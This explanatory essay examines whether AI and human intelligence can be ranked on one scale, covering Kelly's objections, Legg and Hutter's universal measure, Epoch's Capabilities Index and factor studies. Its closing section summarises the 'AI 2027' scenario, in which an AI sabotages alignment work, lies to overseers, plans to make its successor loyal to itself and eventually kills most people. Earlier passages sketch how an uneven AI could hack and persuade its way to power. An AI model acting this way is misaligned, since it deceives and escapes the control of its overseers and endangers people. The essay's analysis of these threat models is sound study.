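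The New Atlantis essay also raises a moral objection. People who ranked one another by a single number have sometimes treated it as a measure of worth, and a century ago eugenicists argued for sterilising those with low scores. By that reasoning, a machine that scored higher than a person would be worth more. The essay admits that a single measure of intelligence need not be a measure of worth, and that people who are good at some mental tasks tend to be good at others. The moral objection is therefore a reason to use the number carefully, but it isn't evidence that intelligence is more than one quantity.

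Bostrom agrees with part of Kelly's criticism. In the same book, he imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455, and says that nobody would have any idea what it could do. Kelly himself sometimes ranks minds. His essay's list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which creates a still greater one. This is Good's machine, and calling one mind "greater" than another assumes that minds can be compared.

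### Ranking two lists

Suppose tests measure three abilities, so that each mind has a list of three scores. To reduce a list to one number, somebody has to choose how much each ability counts:

overall score = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + w₃ × a₃

Here the *a*'s are the scores and the *w*'s are weights that add up to 1. The table compares an average person with two hypothetical AIs.

| | Programming | Persuasion | Repairing machines | Overall, equal weights | Overall, weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
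|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Uneven AI | 90 | 80 | 20 | 63 | 33 |
| All-round AI | 90 | 80 | 60 | 77 | 65 |

With equal weights, the uneven AI beats the person by 63 to 50. If repair counts for most of the score, the AI loses by 33 to 50. Only the weights differ, so we can't tell from the test scores alone which of the two is smarter. Kelly's objection is correct here and whenever each mind is better than the other at something, because each can then score higher under some choice of weights.

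Equal weights are no more neutral than any others. Persuasion and repair have no natural units, so one could multiply all the repair scores by five. The person would then score 50, 50 and 250 and the uneven AI would score 90, 80 and 100, so the person would have the higher simple average, 117 to 90.

But a comparison that depends on weights can still be useful. Economists face the same problem when comparing living standards in two countries that consume different things, and they use prices as weights. Abilities have no agreed prices, but the purpose of the comparison often determines the weights, as when a company wants to hire a programmer. We can also check how extreme the weights must be to change the answer. If programming and persuasion count equally, the person beats the uneven AI only when repair makes up more than 54 per cent of the total. The claim that this AI is smarter for most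 purposes is meaningful, and for most jobs it would be true.

The all-round AI scores higher than the person on every ability, so it wins with both sets of weights and would win with any others. It would also win if the repair scores were multiplied by five.

### The centre fielder

The reply from Princeton CITP argues that even if intelligence has many dimensions, one mind can be more intelligent than another by being superior in all of them. In its baseball example, a centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, hit accurately and hit hard. These are different skills, but every professional centre fielder is far better at each of them than the reply's author, and therefore better at playing centre field. The reply leaves open whether machine intelligence has many dimensions.

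This refutes Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A reader of the reply objected that people know which skills a centre fielder needs but have no such list for intelligence. The objection is fair, and the longer the list of abilities, the harder it is for an AI to surpass people at all of them. If an AI had a 95 per cent chance of beating people at each of 100 abilities, and the chances were independent, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of beating them at all 100. The chance would be higher if the abilities tended to rise and fall together.

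The baseball example doesn't refute two parts of Kelly's view. One is that the phrase has no definite meaning for a mind with uneven abilities, such as an AI that programs better than nearly everyone but cannot reliably do a plumber's job. The other is his prediction that "no one entity will do all we do better". He might be wrong about that, but describing a mind that is better at everything doesn't show that anyone can build one.

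The Princeton reply also changes the takeover story slightly. According to the reply, machines will pass people gradually, in one dimension after another, and have been doing so for years. There would then be no single day on which AI became smarter than people. Politicians who planned to act on that day would keep waiting while machines passed people in more dimensions.

### The abilities that bring power

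An AI would not have to beat people at everything to be dangerous. People are worse than squirrels at remembering acorns, to use Kelly's example, but they decide which forests squirrels can live in. They need to be better only at the skills that bring power over other species, such as making tools and working together in large groups. Bostrom's list of superpowers is an attempt to identify the equivalent skills for an AI.

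Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, offer some support for this reply in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Like Kelly, they see human intelligence as specialised, but they argue that people have still achieved a great deal, so AI need not be general to be powerful. They are thinking of usefulness, though the same reasoning applies to danger.

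In the example, the uneven AI is excellent at programming and persuasion but bad at repairing machines. It could write software to break into bank accounts, then pay or persuade people to do its repairs. Because it couldn't maintain power stations and chip factories itself, it would have a reason to keep those people alive and cooperative, at least until it had robots to replace them. A takeover would be much harder to imagine if the AI were instead bad at planning and lost track of anything that took longer than a day.

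A weakness can also give opponents a way to win. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program that played far better than any human. He used a strategy that another computer program had discovered, slowly surrounding a group of the AI's stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board. The program missed a danger that even beginners can see. An AI that was superhuman at hacking might have similar blind spots, although nobody could count on finding them in time.

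Kelly's objection therefore gives little reassurance about takeover, because an AI with uneven abilities could still be good at what a takeover requires. The objection is more useful as advice on how to assess the danger. We learn little about the danger an AI poses by asking whether it is smarter than people. It is better to ask which abilities a takeover would require and how good the AI is at each.

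### A single score for every possible mind

Two AI researchers had proposed the universal measure that Kelly thought nobody had. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter collected definitions of intelligence by experts and summed them up as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. IQ would not do for machines, because it only compares a person with other people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their summary into a formula:

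Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The letter π stands for the agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program, and μ for an environment, such as a game or a maze, that gives out rewards. V is the total reward, between 0 and 1, the agent can expect to collect there. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The formula multiplies each reward by a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity, then adds up the results for every environment a computer could simulate. A 10-bit environment gets about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one.

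Because there are infinitely many environments, Legg and Hutter could not give them all equal weight. They favoured the simple ones because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. In an intelligence test, for example, the expected next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58, and a candidate who gave that answer would get no marks.

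The measure gives some sensible results. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well in the past scores higher, since it learns a little in almost every environment. Legg and Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

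This is a single scale of intelligence, but it has the same problem as the three test scores. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. The weights also depend on the choice of reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to describe the environments. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language changes the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, but a 10-bit reduction makes an environment count about a thousand times as much.

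Hutter himself later showed how much this dependence on weights undermines the score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the score "entirely subjective". AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run, gets the highest possible score with the usual weights. They then invent an environment that never rewards AIXI, because of its first action, and gives full rewards to any agent that starts differently. If this environment has nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to zero. With another choice of weights, an agent that always does nothing scores close to the maximum. Both results come from putting most of the weight where the favoured agent does well, which is also how the person beat the uneven AI.

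Few people would design a test with these weights. Leike and Hutter regard them as unnatural, but also report that nobody has found a natural choice. Legg and Hutter proved that one can define a single scale for all minds, which may encourage Kelly's critics. But there are many such scales, and which mind ranks highest depends on the scale.

Another of Leike and Hutter's results limits the reply from baseball. No agent is better than another in every environment a computer could simulate, because for any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards the choice only one of them makes. Legg and Hutter give an example in which someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who answers yes gets the note, so a clever player soon says yes every time. At the thirteenth note, the questioner shoots players who say yes, so a less clever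 player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

Kelly is right that intelligence cannot be ranked on a single scale across all possible tasks. Comparing two minds on every ability makes sense only for a limited list of abilities, such as those people use to earn a living. The takeover story requires only that limited comparison, because skill at tasks where good sense leads to worse results would not help anyone gain control of the world.

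### The Swiss army knife

Kelly's other main objection is that human minds are not general-purpose. He had already written in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (Kelly, 2015) that human thinking is "not general at all", citing software that can pick out one face among three billion people, which no human brain could do. In the 2017 essay he places the human mind in a corner of the space of possible minds, because evolution shaped it for survival on one planet. He expects AI to fill other parts of that space with hundreds of new kinds of mind, as different from human thought as a propeller is from a flapping wing.

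He also argues that no machine will do everything well, because engineers always face trade-offs. A Swiss army knife, for example, does many jobs but none as well as a proper tool. Goldfeder and colleagues agree. They conclude that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry, because a model trained on several tasks can get worse at each when the tasks compete for its capacity.

A trade-off limits what a mind can do with fixed resources, but an AI may have far more resources than a person. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, whereas a company can give an AI a building full of chips. Suppose each mind has points to divide among the three abilities, and the person has 150 and puts 50 into each. An AI with 150 points can overtake the person at programming only by falling behind at something else, but an AI with 300 can put 100 into each and beat the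 person at all three. As Kelly says, a specialised AI that put all 300 into programming would be a much better programmer, but the general one would still beat the person at everything.

Kelly's comparison with physical machines has a similar weakness. He points out that two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, even though machines as a group do. But an AI agent can use other programs for tasks it does badly or can't do itself. It can use a calculator for arithmetic, for example, or run a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It would make little difference to a takeover whether one AI had all the abilities or they were spread across several AIs that worked together.

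### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems, which Chollet used to argue against the intelligence explosion, also seem to support Kelly. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method beats the others on average over all possible search problems.

A small example shows why they hold. A world produces three symbols, each 0 or 1, and a program is given the first two and guesses the third. There are eight possible worlds, from 000 to 111. A program that always guesses a repeat of the second symbol is right in four of them (000, 011, 100 and 111). One that always guesses a change is right in the other four. Any other rule is also right in four, because each opening pair is followed by 0 in one world and by 1 in another.

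The result depends on treating all eight worlds as equally likely. Suppose instead that 000 and 111 each occur 30 per cent of the time, and the other six share the remaining 40 per cent equally. Guessing a repeat is then right about 73 per cent of the time, and guessing a change only 27 per cent. The real world is much more like this, because its patterns tend to last. A bridge that held yesterday, for example, will probably hold today. Yudkowsky answered Chollet along these lines, and Legg and Hutter note that most conceivable environments have too little structure for anyone to learn from.

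The objection is still partly right in a world with patterns. The program that guesses repeats would do badly where the symbols alternate, so each mind still has to suit the problems it meets. Goldfeder and colleagues are right to conclude that no machine with limited energy could be excellent at everything computable. But the theorems also apply to people, so they give people no advantage. An AI that was as useless as people are at patternless problems could still be better than people at all the others.

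### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI had the same dispute. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He thinks human intelligence only seems general to humans. He gave the example of chess, saying "we suck" at it because human brains lack the memory to search through enough moves.

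Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any practical system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a human brain could in theory learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data, and that AI models could too. He added that it was amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

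Goldfeder and colleagues responded in their 2026 paper that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Kelly had used the same argument against silicon minds in 2017.

Both sides use "general" in a way that makes their own claim easy to defend. Hassabis's standard is very low, since a home computer from the 1980s could run any program that a modern one can if it had unlimited time and memory. No mind could meet LeCun's standard, and most of the problems that people cannot handle have no pattern and no use. The range of things a mind can learn in practice falls between these two standards. People have learned surgery, plumbing and quantum physics within a few years of study, though evolution prepared them for none of these, and no other animal comes close. Chollet's description of human intelligence as general "in a limited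 sense" seems about right. Goldfeder and colleagues reject it as a contradiction, but "general" can mean broad without meaning unlimited, as it does in "general hospital".

One paper proposes judging AI by how fast it learns new tasks. This is a sensible measure, but somebody would still have to decide how much each task matters, because a machine might learn chess in an hour and need years to learn to fold shirts. The paper leaves that question open.

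LeCun and Hassabis disagree more about the word than about the future. Fortune (2026) reported in January that both had said at Davos that the language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called them "nowhere near" it. LeCun expects machines to reach it by other means. A commenter in the forum discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that they will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". His paper with Goldfeder sets a similar goal, an AI that can learn to exceed people at any task they can do. Such an AI would be better than people at every ability they have, and would fit most definitions of superintelligence.

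LeCun said on the podcast that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate, so his reason for not fearing a takeover does not depend on whether intelligence is general. He is objecting to the fourth step of the story. Bostrom's answer is that an AI with no wish to dominate anyone could still take control as a means to some other goal.

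## The Epoch Capabilities Index and whether one number can describe AI ability

Since 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has ranked AI models with its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each model a single number, which Epoch AI compares to the result of an IQ test. It is a partial test of Kevin Kelly's argument that nobody can rank minds on a single line, because if the abilities of AI models were largely unrelated, a single number would predict their test scores badly.

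### From many test scores to one number

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two. At first every model scores close to zero, and soon the best ones get nearly everything right, so no single benchmark can compare the models of 2019 with those of 2026. Most models have also been tested on only a few of the available benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the index, uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores a complete table would hold.

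Their solution is to link the tests through the models that took more than one. Suppose models A and B took an easy test, and B and C took a hard one. A and C have no test in common, but we can compare each of them with B. The index makes a great many such comparisons at once, using a formula that psychologists developed for school examinations:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope *α* determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer adjusts all three until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. It uses only the scores, with no information about which tests are hard or which models are new.

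Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives figures for two benchmarks, a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI and a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML one of 0.08. GPT-5 has a capability of 150, so *C* − *D* is 4.6. For ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 is about 0.97, which the formula converts to an expected score of 72 per cent. For WeirdML, the same steps give 59 per cent. A model with a capability of 130 should score about 4 per cent on ARC-AGI and 23 per cent on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models sharply when their capabilities are near its difficulty, while WeirdML separates them over a much wider range.

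The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every value would change none of the predictions. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with temperatures in Celsius, differences on the index are meaningful but ratios aren't, so nobody could use the index to express Alexandr Wang's idea of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people.

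Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that a single number could capture everything a model can do, though they write that "of course" it cannot. The assumption works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variation between models. Some of the errors follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted at repairing software and worse at identifying where a picture was taken, and Google's Gemini models tending to do the reverse.

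### The rise since GPT-4

Epoch's index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. These values shift a little because Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results come in. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Astra's score was 169 by November, and that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, set a new record of 174. The index took 29 months to gain the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and 15 months to gain the next 24.

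Much of the acceleration came with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. Fable 5.2 is above even the faster trend, but Bogaart and colleagues point out that it is a single data point.

The index would be an unreliable way to detect an intelligence explosion. Ho and colleagues tested it on simulated data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, and under realistic conditions it detected the change within two or three months. But on data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of cases on average.

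It is also hard to say what one point means in practice. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If that relationship still holds, the 24-point gain from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 corresponds to tasks about 28 times as long. The same progress would then look linear on the index but exponential in hours of work, which Toby Walsh said could happen with measures of intelligence.

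### Spearman's g

The idea behind the index comes from the study of human intelligence. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor, which he called *g*, contributes to performance on all such tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the strongest common factor in a set of mental tests typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ.

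To find this factor, researchers look for the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. In the simple case where every pair of *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, and *r* is not negative, its share is:

share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

Ten tests with a correlation of 0.5 give a share of 55 per cent, in the middle of the human range. Ten unrelated tests give 10 per cent, because the factor then captures no more than a single test would. With only four tests, the share cannot fall below 25 per cent even if they are unrelated, so a high share is less impressive when there are few tests.

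A share of about half also leaves a lot of room for individual strengths and weaknesses, so someone with a high *g* may still be bad at drawing or mental arithmetic.

Psychologists have confirmed Spearman's correlations many times, but they still disagree about the cause. Spearman attributed them to a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that each test draws on many separate abilities, and that scores correlate because any two tests share some of them. If Thomson is right, *g* is a useful summary of a person's results but doesn't correspond to a single thing in the brain.

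### Looking for a common factor in AI

Researchers have run the same analysis on AI models instead of people. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (the basic skill of predicting text). In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one dominant factor in a much larger sample. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because the benchmarks mostly tested acquired knowledge and they saw little evidence that the models were good at unfamiliar problems.

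Yangjun Ruan and colleagues also found a strong first factor in 2024, and just three factors accounted for about 97 per cent of the variance. Within a family of similar models, these factors rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor and concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Krakauer (2026) found an even stronger single factor, though in far fewer models.

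| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | most of it, from three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66%, from one |
| Ruan and colleagues | about 100 | 8 | about 80%, from the first of three |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75%, from one |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, from one |

Most of these shares are well above the human range. The studies disagree about the number of factors partly because the models changed from year to year, as the *ADELE technical blog* points out.

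Krakauer also thinks the common factor has been weakening. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent among those released since September 2024. He suggests that reasoning models have begun to separate skill at long chains of reasoning from breadth of knowledge. But the later group contained only four models, and random scores for four models on four tests would give the strongest factor a share of roughly 60 per cent. Krakauer accepts that his sample is too small to confirm the split.

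Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second factor in Epoch's own data. The first factor accounts for about half the variance and has positive weights for all the main benchmarks. The second is only just distinguishable from noise. It has high weights for operating a computer and doing office tasks, and low weights for vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague who saw these weights recognised the pattern at once as Claude. The five highest-scoring models on this factor were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

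The difference persisted in newer models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. The choice of tests therefore decides which of this autumn's best models ranks higher, just as the choice of weights did in the earlier comparison of a person with an uneven AI. But at 14 points a year, a 3-point lead is less than three months of progress. GPT-4 is about 40 points behind both models, so the choice of tests hardly matters when comparing them with the best models of 2023.

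### Why the scores rise together

A strong common factor means that a model's results on some tests are a good guide to its results on similar ones, but it does not show that the model has a single underlying ability.

Suppose someone tests children aged 5 to 15 on vocabulary, arithmetic and the long jump. Older children do better at all three, so a single factor accounts for most of the differences, even though learning vocabulary doesn't help a child jump further. AI models from 2019 and 2025 differ in a similar way, since the later ones had more computing power, more data and better training methods. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks on different subjects, but warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes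 a related criticism, that model size is mistaken for a capability in factor analyses.

Psychologists can avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age. The equivalent for AI would be to compare many models of similar size from the same few months. Even that would leave another shared cause, because companies train their models on much the same text from the internet.

The score also depends on which tests Epoch chooses. Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that a computer can present and mark, many of them in mathematics and programming. If Epoch split one benchmark into two similar halves, the skills it tests would count about twice as much, even though the models hadn't changed. A program that excels at only one task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, would get a low score or none.

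Epoch describes two possible worlds that would produce similar test results. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs many tasks, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve each one because customers want them all. Epoch treats Claude's profile as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) adds that the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. That would fit either world, since Anthropic may have worked on mathematics directly, or skill at programming may have carried over.

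A rival measure gives another reason to doubt that one quantity is rising. In 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite being nearly three years apart. On Epoch's index, even GPT-5, which is older than GPT-5.2, is 24 points above GPT-4. Mowshowitz argues that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages and from reasoning. The index has therefore been driven up by at least two factors that did not rise together.

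### Putting a person on the scale

Epoch AI launched the index without a human baseline or a value that would count as AGI. Adding a human baseline would be difficult because the index rates benchmarks by how hard they are for language models, and people find different things hard.

No single value of *C* can predict an ordinary person's scores on both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored about half a per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains mathematics problems that would take specialists weeks, and most people would get none of them right. To predict both scores, the formula would have to put the same person far above every AI model of March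 2026 and also far below the best of them.

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with many co-authors in October 2025, compares AI with people more directly. Its standard is a well-educated adult, and it divides intelligence into ten areas, following a theory that psychologists derived from a century of human test results. Each area counts for 10 points, so an AI that matched the adult in every area would score 100.

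| Area (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total of 57 describes it badly, since it had full marks in two areas and none in another. It could not carry what it learned in one conversation over to later ones, as any new employee can. The table understates how uneven the profile is because scores stop at 10, so GPT-5 got no extra credit for knowing about far more subjects than any educated adult.

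Both models are now old, and weak spots can disappear quickly. Six months after the release of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI claimed that its *GPT-6 Astra* had scored 99.9 per cent on it. The ARC Prize Foundation confirmed that figure for a set-up that uses OpenAI's software to manage what the model keeps from earlier steps. Under the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every company, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

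Astra's two scores measure different things. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing models, but the higher score is a better guide to what an AI agent can do, since companies sell agents together with such software. A score for the model alone leaves out part of the system's ability, and here the software made up for much of what the model lacked.

METR's time horizons also hint that AI ability is uneven. In December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people 4 hours and 49 minutes half the time, but could reach an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of up to 27 minutes. METR has since measured much longer horizons, but the gap between these two still suggests that the tasks that take people longest are not always the hardest for AI. If they were, success would fall steeply at a certain length, and the two horizons would be close together. Instead,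 the model failed some short tasks and completed some very long ones. Part of the gap may be luck, since a model can fail a task one day and complete it the next, so this is weaker evidence than the table of ten areas.

### How much of Kelly's objection survives

A single scale describes language models better than a reader of Kelly's essay would expect. One number predicts most of their scores, and a model rated 174 will beat one rated 126 at almost anything in the benchmarks. But this comparison hardly needs a single scale. GPT-5 at least equals GPT-4 in all ten areas of the table and beats it in seven, so it ranks higher under any weighting of the areas.

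Among models of the same generation, differences in particular skills begin to matter. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which reports on another one-number index, ranks the newer GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 overall but ahead of it in tests of robotics and of building 3D scenes. A customer who wants to control a robot would do better to go by the robotics results than by the overall ranking.

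Kelly's argument is strongest when it compares AI with people. The measurements don't support Bostrom's line from the village idiot to Einstein, because no index puts AI and people on a common scale that fits both. They also give little support to Kelly's prediction that no single AI will do everything better than people. AI's abilities are uneven in 2026, but an AI could still surpass people at every ability a few years later, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast a gap can close.

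For the takeover story, it matters more whether Epoch's deep world or its contingent one is closer to the truth. In a deep world, an AI that became much better at AI research would probably also improve at hacking, persuasion and planning, even if nobody had trained it to. In a contingent world, somebody would have to pay to develop each of those skills separately, which would take time and be easier to notice, unless the AI did this itself. Companies spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which suggests that they expect some skills to need their own training. Epoch proposes testing this with a benchmark on a task so unusual that no developer has trained for it, to see whether the models with the highest general scores also do best there. Such a task would be hard to choose, because nobody outside the companies knows what their models have been trained on.

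## Two scenarios of 2025, "AI 2027" and "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In 2025 two small groups of American researchers told the whole takeover story, from better AI to the loss of human control. The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September. *AI 2027* dates nearly every event, while the book gives no dates but presents its ending as far more certain.

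Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). His co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the group's material as a story.

### From coding agents to a vote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows an imaginary American company called OpenBrain. In 2025, OpenBrain offers AI agents that are impressive but unreliable, and decides to focus on AI that can speed up AI research. The table shows how much faster OpenBrain then finds better algorithms than it would without AI.

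| Date | System | Speed of algorithmic progress | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | Codes well but loses track of long tasks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Nearly matches the best research engineers |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | Outperforms the best programmers |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times | Leaves most of OpenBrain's staff with nothing useful to add |
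| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | Outperforms every human AI researcher |

These figures allow for the bottlenecks that critics of Good's intelligence explosion point to. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed, yet progress is only four times as fast, partly because experiments still take time.

Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and OpenBrain's managers then worry that any delay will let China take the lead. OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mostly by rewarding success at difficult tasks, and rewards honesty only where it can check it. Agent-4 ends up caring about research and influence, and regards its other instructions as a nuisance. It doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain trusts it to design the next system, Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself.

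OpenBrain's researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to Agent-4 and it gets better at some alignment work, as if it had been putting effort into sabotage. In October somebody leaks their memo about these suspicions to the *New York Times*. A committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

### The two endings

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-5 gives such good advice that officials soon depend on it, and both governments let AI run weapons programmes and robot factories. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, neither of which shares its makers' aims, arrange a peace treaty under which a joint successor replaces them. By mid-2030 this successor decides people are too great an obstacle and kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

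In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the vote goes 6–4 the other way, so two people's votes decide whether humanity survives. The researchers cut the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, question them separately and catch them in contradictory lies. They shut Agent-4 down and build Safer-1, which has to reason in plain English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but people can read its plans. A later version is superintelligent and obeys the committee. People live in luxury under a world government that the United States controls, although a small group still decides what the AI does. Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

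*AI 2027* makes all five steps of the takeover story concrete. Its most original step is the last, in which people voluntarily give Agent-5 factories and weapons, so it does not need to hypnotise anyone or win a war. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. This scenario is easier to believe than Bostrom's swarm of microscopic factories, but it relies on a long series of bad political decisions. In the race ending, for example, China offers major concessions in return for a pause, and the American president turns them down.

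The plot also relies on a technical guess that, from Agent-3 onwards, the AIs think in long lists of numbers that people cannot read. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that if the first AIs to automate research still think in readable English, bad aims will be much easier to notice, and the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic".

### How the group made its forecasts

The group wrote the scenario one period at a time, then threw it away and started again. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. For 2025 and 2026, it mostly extended existing trends. To estimate when Agent-3 would arrive, it used METR's time horizons, which had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doublings kept getting shorter, AI could do programming tasks that take people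 years by March 2027. For each later milestone, the group estimated how long people would need without AI, then shortened the estimate to account for AI's help.

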